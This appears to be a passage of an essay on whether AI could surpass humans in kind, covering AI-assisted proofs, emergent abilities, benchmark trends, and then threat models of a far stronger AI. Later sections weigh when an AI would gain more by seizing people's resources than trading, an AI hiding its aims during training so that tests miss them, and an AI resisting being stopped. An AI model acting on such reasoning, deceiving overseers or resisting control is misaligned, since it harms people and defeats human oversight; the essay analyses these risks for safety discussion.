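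People have had more success understanding a different proof. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, one of which proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Less than two weeks later, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked out how the proof works and were surprised that it introduced no new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof draws on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians hadn't found this combination themselves, but they already knew the ideas and could follow how the AI had put them together, so this looks like a difference of degree.

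The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is much harder to judge. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, developed it with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The certificate doesn't cover the more general version of the hypothesis that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

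Nobody fully understands the proof yet, including Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". As of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay him the million dollars it offers for a proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

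People may also have been able to find a proof themselves. On the same day, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft that takes a completely different approach. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If the draft holds up, Claude's advantage on this problem was mainly speed.

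The length of the Lean proof is weak evidence that people could never understand it. Reading one line every ten seconds, for eight hours every day, a person would need about 16 years to finish. But Lean code spells out routine steps that a mathematician would skip, and nobody tried to make this proof readable. The better test is whether mathematicians can find the main ideas and turn them into a proof that they can teach to students. If they do so within a few years, that will be further evidence that people can follow what machines discover. It will be the best evidence so far of a step above human intelligence if mathematicians are still failing decades from now while AI systems use the same ideas to prove many new theorems.

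## What the progress of AI systems shows about steps and slopes

AI researchers can train one design at many sizes, test each version, and look inside it to see what changed. This is similar to rerunning human evolution with slightly larger brains, which nobody can do. Such experiments show how abilities grow in one sort of mind, though not necessarily in ours.

### The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic

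A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. The average error falls smoothly and predictably as models get larger, but particular abilities don't always improve that way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports a significant jump in arithmetic between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the accuracy for adding three-digit numbers as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

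Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. This worried people because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

When a model fails at a task because it is too small, people can easily blame its design instead. GPT-3, for example, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with the same general design because it was larger.

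Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, but the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

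Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored each answer by how many tokens had to change to correct it, the jump became a gradual improvement. By asking more questions, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made the abilities of image-processing networks appear to jump by scoring them strictly enough.

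Critics replied that partial credit can mislead too. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one token wrong, although its answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, a measure of how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. On four-way questions, a model that always gives each option 25% gets a better Brier score than one that always gives option A 100%, though neither knows anything about the questions. A few abilities, such as naming chemical elements from their atomic numbers, also jumped under measures that do give partial credit.

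The scoring explains much of the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. There were also no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show whether accuracy rose gradually. This step in performance still matters to anyone who needs the right total, because one wrong digit makes a bill wrong, but it is not evidence of a step in architecture.

### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most graphs of model size against ability show a single model at each size. But training starts from random numbers, so a second run with the same design and data produces a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that usually added the longer numbers correctly and one that nearly always failed.

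The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger. Someone who trained one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump, a fairly smooth rise or even a temporary fall, depending on luck. The runs still fell into two groups with a continuous measure of error, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't cover these cases. There was also a real minimum size, since models with only one layer of processing never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide that layer was.

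In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. Of 80 runs with six-layer models, most followed the correct rule every time, while some never did. So two models with the same architecture can look different in kind when they have only learned different things.

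In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They used Pythia, a family of public models with many saved copies from each training run, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated list. After the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model had to predict 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared abruptly and at a different time in each run, though usually earlier in larger models.

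The change came when the models learned which earlier tokens to use. These models are transformers, the design behind nearly all modern language models, and they use a mechanism called attention to select the earlier tokens that matter for predicting the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the model spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one part attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy. When the researchers imposed attention patterns from a copy saved just after the jump on a copy saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability.

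A new attention pattern is a new route for information, so it is in a small way a step in architecture, even though no engineer redesigned anything. Such a step can happen while a model's average error falls smoothly. But these were tiny models doing simple tasks, and nobody has trained a leading model hundreds of times to see whether its abilities vary the same way.

Larger surveys find slopes instead of steps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that compared 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 tests showed a sharp jump as models got larger. We would expect this if each model acquires abilities abruptly but at different points, because many staggered jumps average out to a slope. But it is not strong evidence for that explanation, because differences in the models' developers and training data would also blur a jump that they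 all shared.

### A steady index and a sudden rise on one test

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the highest score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167, so the pace since GPT-5 in August 2025 has been closer to 16 points a year.

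Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. This test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score when the test came out in March 2026, at 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September.

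The two measures may be recording the same progress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses an item response model, with AI models as the test-takers. The model estimates how difficult each test is and how steeply scores on it rise with capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post, applies this to tests whose questions are all about equally hard. On such a test, as on a single task given to animals, results can go from almost no successes to mostly successes while the index rises by a few points.

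We can estimate roughly how steep ARC-AGI-3 would have to be for steady general progress to produce this result. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 on the index and Opus 5 scores 161.6. If we treat the ARC score as a success rate, the odds of success rose about 86-fold between these models, so they roughly doubled with each index point. On a test that steep, scores would go from 0.1% to 99.9% within about 20 index points, or less than a year and a half at the current pace. Steady general progress could therefore explain the result, but so could a sudden gain in the particular skills these games require, and we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

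### How far the method makes the index smooth

The index is smooth partly because it averages over many tests. A leap on one test barely moves it, and the statistical model behind the index can fit the leap with an unusually steep slope for that test. The line also follows only the highest score so far, which by definition never falls. Individual scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The width of that interval equals about five months of progress, so the index could easily miss a jump of two or three points.

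However, the method doesn't force progress to follow a straight line over time, because the calculation uses test scores and not release dates. If a new model did much better on nearly every test, its index score would jump too. The index can also show changes of pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that growth rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward, and that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The straight line since late 2024 is therefore good evidence against a large, general jump in that period, but only weak evidence against jumps in particular abilities.

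Whether progress follows a straight line or an exponential curve also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the index's scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It adds that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. If that relationship holds, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean that the time horizon doubles about every four months, or grows about sevenfold each year.

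A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is close to or beyond that of the longest tasks, and a few extra successes can change the estimate greatly. For this reason, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. If AI had made a sudden leap since then, this measure might not have shown it.

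### One model with two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context. A model's context is the text it can consult while it works, including the record of what it has already tried. In a long game, this record can become too large or cluttered to use well, so the software may need to shorten it or keep the important parts available.

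Both tests used the same model, so the difference of 37 percentage points came from the software around it. That software is part of the architecture if "architecture" includes memory and routes for information, as it does for Barron and colleagues. But a person who keeps forgetting the rules of a game might improve just as much with a notebook, without getting better at working out rules.

Better models must also account for much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, because both scores came from the foundation's standard setup, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The software and the model probably interact, since a notebook helps only a player who knows what to write in it. Running older models with the new software would show how much. If Opus 4.6 still scored near zero, the software would have enhanced an ability that Astra already had. If it did nearly as well as Astra,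 its low score in March would have come mostly from poor memory.

This makes sudden improvements harder to predict from tests of the model alone. A company can change the software around a model in days, without training anything, and the finished system may then do things it failed to do in earlier tests.

### Why written steps matter

The clearest known architectural step in AI came from letting models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at once, so a longer problem gives it more to process but no more layers to do it in. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

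Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and somebody swaps two cups at a time. A machine with five internal states, one for each position of the ball, can follow it through any number of swaps. Most theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for every number of swaps, which would mean that a transformer that has to answer at once can't either. But a transformer can check whether brackets balance, because it can count them all at once, while a machine with a fixed number of states fails once the brackets are nested deeply enough. Each machine can do something the other can't, so neither is a step above the other.

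The cup problem becomes easy if the transformer can write. It notes where the ball is after each swap, and then needs only its last note and the next swap to continue. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what different amounts of writing allow:

| Written steps allowed | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
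| A number that grows with the logarithm of the input's length | Slightly more |
| A number proportional to the input's length | Also everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| Any number up to a fixed power of the input's length | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in that sort of time |

These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed while inputs grow without limit, and that the model stores its internal numbers with limited precision. The claim that writing adds anything also relies on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists accept. The positive results use a slightly modified transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

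Real problems have limited length, so the lack of written steps may matter less in practice. A transformer could combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine pairs of those, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve such problems if its number of layers grows this slowly, and found that trained models needed about as many layers as the theory predicted. As with brackets, the limits of a machine from the lower class may not show up on real problems if the machine is large enough.

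Experiments mostly agree with the theory. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems that need many steps in a row, such as combining a series of rearrangements. Writing out the steps greatly improved the models' accuracy, especially when they had few layers. But models can't always make use of written steps. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason in writing worked better than asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training on worked examples made written steps useful for eight-digit addition in models with just 40 million parameters. The architecture allowed a better method in both cases, but smaller models had to be trained to use it.

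In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini raised the highest score on Epoch AI's index from 130.0 to 136.6. DeepSeek's V3, a non-reasoning model, scored 133.1, and R1, a reasoning model based on it, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. Both gains were 6.6 points, which is nearly six months of progress at the current pace, though the uncertainty intervals are wide. The best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

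So this change seems to have produced both a modest jump and a steeper slope. Written steps may not be the only cause, because reasoning models were also given a great deal of new training that rewarded correct answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models were released. It says only that the two roughly coincide.

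This step also did not give AI an ability that people lack, since people have always been able to reason in stages and keep notes. A model that can write out enough reasoning can already solve whatever an ordinary computer can solve in comparable time. Writing more would let it solve larger problems, but a further step in the kinds of problems it can solve would have to come from something else.

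### Strange intelligence

An AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities alongside surprising mistakes. An image classifier may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such mistake doesn't show that the system is unintelligent, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people are.

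They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so they conclude that any single score is arbitrary. They therefore reject the usual picture in which AI moves from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. A system could become dangerous or extremely useful without ever resembling a person.

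This is a good objection to placing AI on Urban's staircase, where a machine above us is better than us at everything. Like Kelly's similar objection, it is a weaker objection to ranking minds at all, since we can still rank one mind above another if it is better at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. They may be right, but a particular advantage can disappear quickly. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was a very good example of a task that people found easy and AI could hardly do, but six months later it no longer was.

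### Whether AI has one general ability

AI models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models on one set of tests and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variation in performance. Psychologists find a similar general factor in people, who tend to do well or badly across many different mental tests.

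But a shared factor doesn't have to be a single ability inside the models. If we tested children aged four to sixteen on reading, running and arithmetic, the scores would rise together because older children are better at all three. Language models likewise differ greatly in size and amount of training, and increasing either improves many abilities at once. A better test would compare models of similar size and training to see whether those that are good at one thing are still good at the rest.

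Sun and Wang's survey gives some evidence against a single factor. According to Berti and colleagues, performance on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning was closely connected with other abilities, but mathematics and truthfulness were more independent and sometimes declined as general reasoning improved. Epoch's index would hide such a trade-off because it gives each model a single number. The evidence fits a strong common trend with exceptions. An AI that is far ahead of us overall will probably be ahead in most things, but we can't infer from its total score that it is ahead in any particular one.

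### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

AI that improves AI research could make a slope much steeper. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. An AI could lead a quarter of the projects while the slowest part of each one still depended on people or on chips that are in short supply.

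The index is a more independent check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, suggests using it to detect the rapid acceleration that automated research might cause. By Epoch AI's figures, the highest score rose about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at about the same rate between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so there was no clear acceleration up to then.

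That doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and everything else had gone at the usual speed. Research would have been about 35% faster, and the index would have risen by about 19 points a year instead of 14. After six months the difference would be only 2.5 points, less than half the width of the interval around a typical leading score. A speed-up of that size could have begun early in 2026 without being visible yet.

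AI could also be speeding up its own development while growth stays steady, if the remaining problems are getting harder. AI companies have spent far more on chips each year, yet the index has risen at roughly the same rate, which suggests that each new point takes more effort than the last. AI's help might be part of why progress hasn't slowed. A company could measure the effect of that help directly by giving similar research teams the same number of chips, letting only some of them use its best AI, and comparing how much each team improves the next model.

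## What a large gap would mean for trade, coexistence and control

Nobody knows how far AI will get ahead of people, but we can ask what would follow if the gap became very large. The ant comparison suggests that we would have nothing to offer the AI, that it would harm us without noticing, and that we could do nothing about it. How people treat ants, apes and one another supports only part of this.

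### Why we don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this reply misunderstands why we don't. Ants could do many things we want, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, keeping other insects off crops, carrying glue to a crack, or staying out of our kitchens. Most people assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it if they did. We can get almost none of these benefits by force, because killing a colony gains us only its dirt and a few crumbs.

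Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, which would pay a human cleaner at $35 an hour for less than nine minutes. The ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accept sugar, and she raises this to $5 because they would need a reason to give up foraging. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony can carry about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the cafeteria's customers drop less than 50 grams of crumbs. The estimate is very rough, and few customers would want to eat with the ants around, but it suggests that ants could do work worth paying for.

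Grace thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't explain a job to ants or offer them payment for it, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AI can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Exchanges with insects work when nobody has to explain anything. Grace notes that farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people could wipe out bees but protect them out of self-interest, because bees pollinate crops.

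Grace argues that trade needs few shared ideas, so we might be able to trade with a very advanced AI even if it had ideas we couldn't understand. If we could offer ants a plate of honey to leave the house, for example, both sides would gain.

However, communication also makes coercion possible. We can't hire ants to clean a floor or force them to do it, because they wouldn't understand an offer or a threat, but people would understand an AI's threats.

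Grace also concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AI might become very powerful well before that, so we could remain useful for some niche tasks for a while. How long would depend on how soon AI could build machines that did the same work more cheaply.

### When trade pays and when seizure pays more

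The theory of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo, gives economists a standard reason to think that the weaker party can still trade. Two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, when each makes what it gives up least to make and they swap.

In Grace's cafeteria, trade is clearly the better choice for the stronger party. A human cleaner who needs half an hour a day costs the owner $17.50 a day. Ants that did the same work for $5 would save the owner $12.50 a day, while seizing everything the ants own would gain the owner only some soil. The ants are valuable to the owner almost entirely for their work, and they use almost nothing the owner wants.

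*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example where the stronger party gains more by taking the weaker party's resources than by trading. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. Both gain, but the AI saves only 10 joules. If it took the 10,000 joules that the person spent on the video, it could make 500 videos.

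Seizure is therefore worth a thousand times as much to the AI as trade. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, seizure would be worth trying whenever the chance of success was better than one in a thousand. (The post's figure of one in 50,000 leaves out the lost trade.) Laws and defences could give the AI a reason to trade by making failure worse for it, but the protection would then come from those measures rather than from comparative advantage.

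Ricardo's theory is still correct here, but it compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that this comparison assumes each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, the dictator would still have wanted each country to make what it was best at making, but whether the Portuguese benefited would have depended on what the dictator wanted for them.

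Countries today usually trade with weaker neighbours instead of invading them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* suggests several reasons, including that much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which are hard to take over, and that wars damage the invader and are often unpopular at home. An AI that could replace both the people and the infrastructure would have much less reason not to invade.

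### Whether self-interest would restrain the AI

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses economic models to argue that even an AI that cared nothing for people might treat them tolerably. He thinks the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cares little about its future income. For example, if rival AIs each controlled a territory, one that took too much from its people would lose them to the others.

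Thompson's argument about a single dominant AI resembles an old argument about kings. A bandit who passes through a village once takes everything, while a ruler who means to stay takes less so that the villagers keep producing. Suppose an AI can either seize everything people have this year, worth 100 units, or tax them 30 units a year indefinitely. After a seizure, people have less reason to produce, so the AI gets only 10 units a year from then on. If it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, taxing is worth 300 units to it and seizing 190, so it taxes. At 50%, taxing is worth 60 and seizing 110, so it seizes. Taxing is the better choice above about 78%. Thompson expects AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

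The result depends heavily on what the AI earns after the seizure. Suppose it can run its own machines on the land and energy it has taken, as in the hamburger example, and earns 40 units a year instead of 10. For an AI that values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the seizure is then worth 460, compared with 300 for the taxes. Seizure is worth more than taxes however patient the AI is, and the difference grows the longer it expects to use the land. Thompson assumes that people's work stays valuable because the AI has better things to do than mine zinc, but this is a weak reason if the AI can make cheap machines to mine it.

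Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. If people refuse to produce more than they need to live on, there is little to steal, so the AI may gain more by paying them in advance for future work. This would work only if the AI couldn't force them to produce, as slave owners often have. Thompson accepts that his model of a dominant AI covers slavery. He argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output, so people could avoid what he calls catastrophe and still be slaves.

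Even if the AI seized nothing, people might not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not whether the pay will be enough. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some tasks after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. If a machine can do a job for less than the cost of a worker's food, an employer who cares only about cost won't pay the worker enough to eat.

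*AGI will not make labor worthless* takes the opposite view, arguing that people differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it, and that the humans who own AIs will spend their gains on things other humans can produce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds that a radiologist can keep the tasks that need judgement, because the computing power those tasks would use could instead diagnose thousands of other scans. These arguments are good reasons to expect people to keep some work while computing power is scarce and people own the AIs. They are much weaker if the gap is so large that the owners have lost control.

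### Why ants are abundant and great apes are endangered

People destroy ants' nests without a thought, yet ants as a whole are doing very well. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) combined 489 studies and estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion. They contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, more than all wild birds and mammals together and about a fifth as much as all humans. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) puts this at 2.5 million ants for every person. It says the true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out most ants in the soil and many in the treetops, although researchers may also have sampled undisturbed places too often, which could make the estimate too high.

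The total doesn't show declines in individual species. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (2025) used genetic data to reconstruct the history of ant populations in Fiji and found that 79% of the species that live only there are in decline. The declines began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and have sped up in the past 300, while ant species that reached the islands recently are spreading. Species sensitive to habitat disturbance were the most likely to be declining. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*, the researchers could not identify the exact cause but suspect human activity.

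Comparing humans with ants in general is too comforting, because there are more than 15,000 species of ants and only one of humans. If an AI changed the Earth as much as people have changed Fiji, humans could die out while other life survived.

Great apes are much closer to us in intelligence than ants are, but are doing much worse than ants. Re:wild's *The world’s 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* reports that every kind of great ape is at risk of extinction. About 800 Tapanuli orangutans and fewer than 250 adult Cross River gorillas are left. In *The APES Atlas* (2026), Ordaz-Nemeth and Bazina found that hunting was the most widespread threat where gorillas live, followed by logging, farming and mining.

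So what happens to the weaker party depends more on competition for resources than on the size of the gap. Apes need forests that people want for timber and farmland, and some people also want the apes for meat. Many ants can live under a pavement or in a field without causing people much trouble. Ants also recover from losses faster, since a queen can produce thousands of workers, while a chimpanzee usually has one baby about every five years. People resemble apes in both respects, because we need a lot of land and raise our children slowly.

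Care can save a species even when people want its land. According to *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*, the Virunga mountain gorillas declined drastically in the 1970s, stabilised in the 1980s and have increased steadily since. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* puts the world's mountain gorilla population at slightly over 1,000, in two patches of forest surrounded by dense human populations. Vets treat the Virunga gorillas and staff check on them daily, as part of what *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) calls "extreme conservation". Most people do nothing for gorillas, but a few who cared were able to protect them from the rest. Similarly, not every AI would have to care about people, as long as those that did could restrain the others. But the gorillas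 still have no say in how much forest they get.

Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave us alone because space contains so much more than the Earth does. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that used the rest of the Sun's output would lose almost nothing by sparing it. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with no interest in us would have no reason to give up even that much. He is right that indifference alone would not protect us, but with so little to give up, an AI would need to care about us only very slightly to spare us. If it devoted one billionth of the Sun's energy to our welfare, it could give us twice the sunlight that the Earth gets now. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* notes that Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might care about us at least a little.

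Until an AI can use the resources in space, it would depend on the same land, metals and power stations as we do. Leaving them to us would mean giving up a large share of what it could have, so a slight preference for our survival might not be enough to protect us. The preference would also have to be for the right thing, since an AI could satisfy a weak wish for humans to exist by keeping a few thousand people in a reserve.

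### Ants did not design us

People design, train and test AI systems, whereas ants had no such influence over humans. Developers choose what a system learns from, run the same test on it a thousand times, examine its internal workings, and can retrain it or switch it off. The ant comparison therefore leaves out most of what people could do to make AI safe.

But designing a system does not guarantee control over its aims. Developers may give it the wrong goal, or they may give it the right goal but it may learn a different one that worked equally well in training. Some of the small models that learned to turn statements into questions had learned a cruder rule, and the mistake showed only on new sentences. Similarly, an AI's aims could differ from the intended ones in a situation that nobody thought to test.

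A capable AI might also hide its aims. Thompson notes that an advanced system could have strong incentives to do so during training, and that developers can't yet reliably tell when and why even simple systems will pursue particular subgoals. Behavioral tests are therefore least reliable for the most dangerous systems. A way to read a system's aims directly from its internal activity would help much more, because developers would no longer have to rely mainly on good behavior in tests.

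The designers' advantage is greatest before the gap becomes large. They can study weaker systems, whose mistakes do less damage, and refuse to build stronger ones until they know how to control them. Once a system can resist changes, having designed it may no longer help them control it.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people could control a much more intelligent AI. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he said he knew of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. His only example was a baby controlling its mother, which he said took a lot of evolution to make possible. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them.

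A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can make her get up at night, but it can't choose where the family lives. Its crying works because she already cares about it, and the baby did nothing to make her care. So the example is a better argument for making AI care about us than for keeping AI under our orders.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected Hinton's picture of AI as a mother and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead wanted engineers to build systems that can act only on goals people give them, within fixed limits. He has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. That may be true, but an AI whose only goal was to finish a task could still resist people who tried to stop it.

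*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether the more intelligent species always ends up in charge. Humans dominate chimpanzees, but this is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet they don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The post suggests that something sets humans apart from all other animals, and that we don't know whether anything similar will set AI apart from us. This is a good objection to a general law, but even a single case is a reason for caution when the possible loss is so great.

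In the comments, a reader describes the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A less intelligent driver can win by committing first, for example by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, so that the other driver has to swerve or die. But this works only if the less intelligent side can hurt the other, and an AI could try to remove that threat before the game began.

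There are also more counterexamples than Hinton's remark suggests. Politicians control scientists who are cleverer than they are, though the gap is small and both live under the same laws. In a more extreme case, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which has no brain, makes an infected carpenter ant leave its nest, climb a plant and clamp its jaws shut before the fungus kills it. The fungus can do this because it grows inside the ant's body and has evolved to exploit it. People also have access to the inside of an AI, which is some reason for hope, but they have had far less time to learn how to control AI than the fungus had to evolve.

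### Other comparisons

The ant comparison combines four claims. The table shows how far each of five comparisons supports them.

| AI would be to us as... | Very large gap in intelligence | We could not understand it | It would be indifferent | We would have nothing to bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are to ants | Yes | Yes | Mostly | In practice, because ants can't make an offer |
| Humans are to chimpanzees | Yes, but smaller | Mostly | Partly, since some people protect them | Mostly |
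| Parents are to young children | Yes, but temporary | Only at first | No | Mostly, but parents provide for them anyway |
| Colonisers were to colonised peoples | No | No | Often | No, but the colonisers often broke their promises |
| Corporations are to individual people | No, though they have far more knowledge and resources | Partly | Often | No, because people have labour, money and votes |

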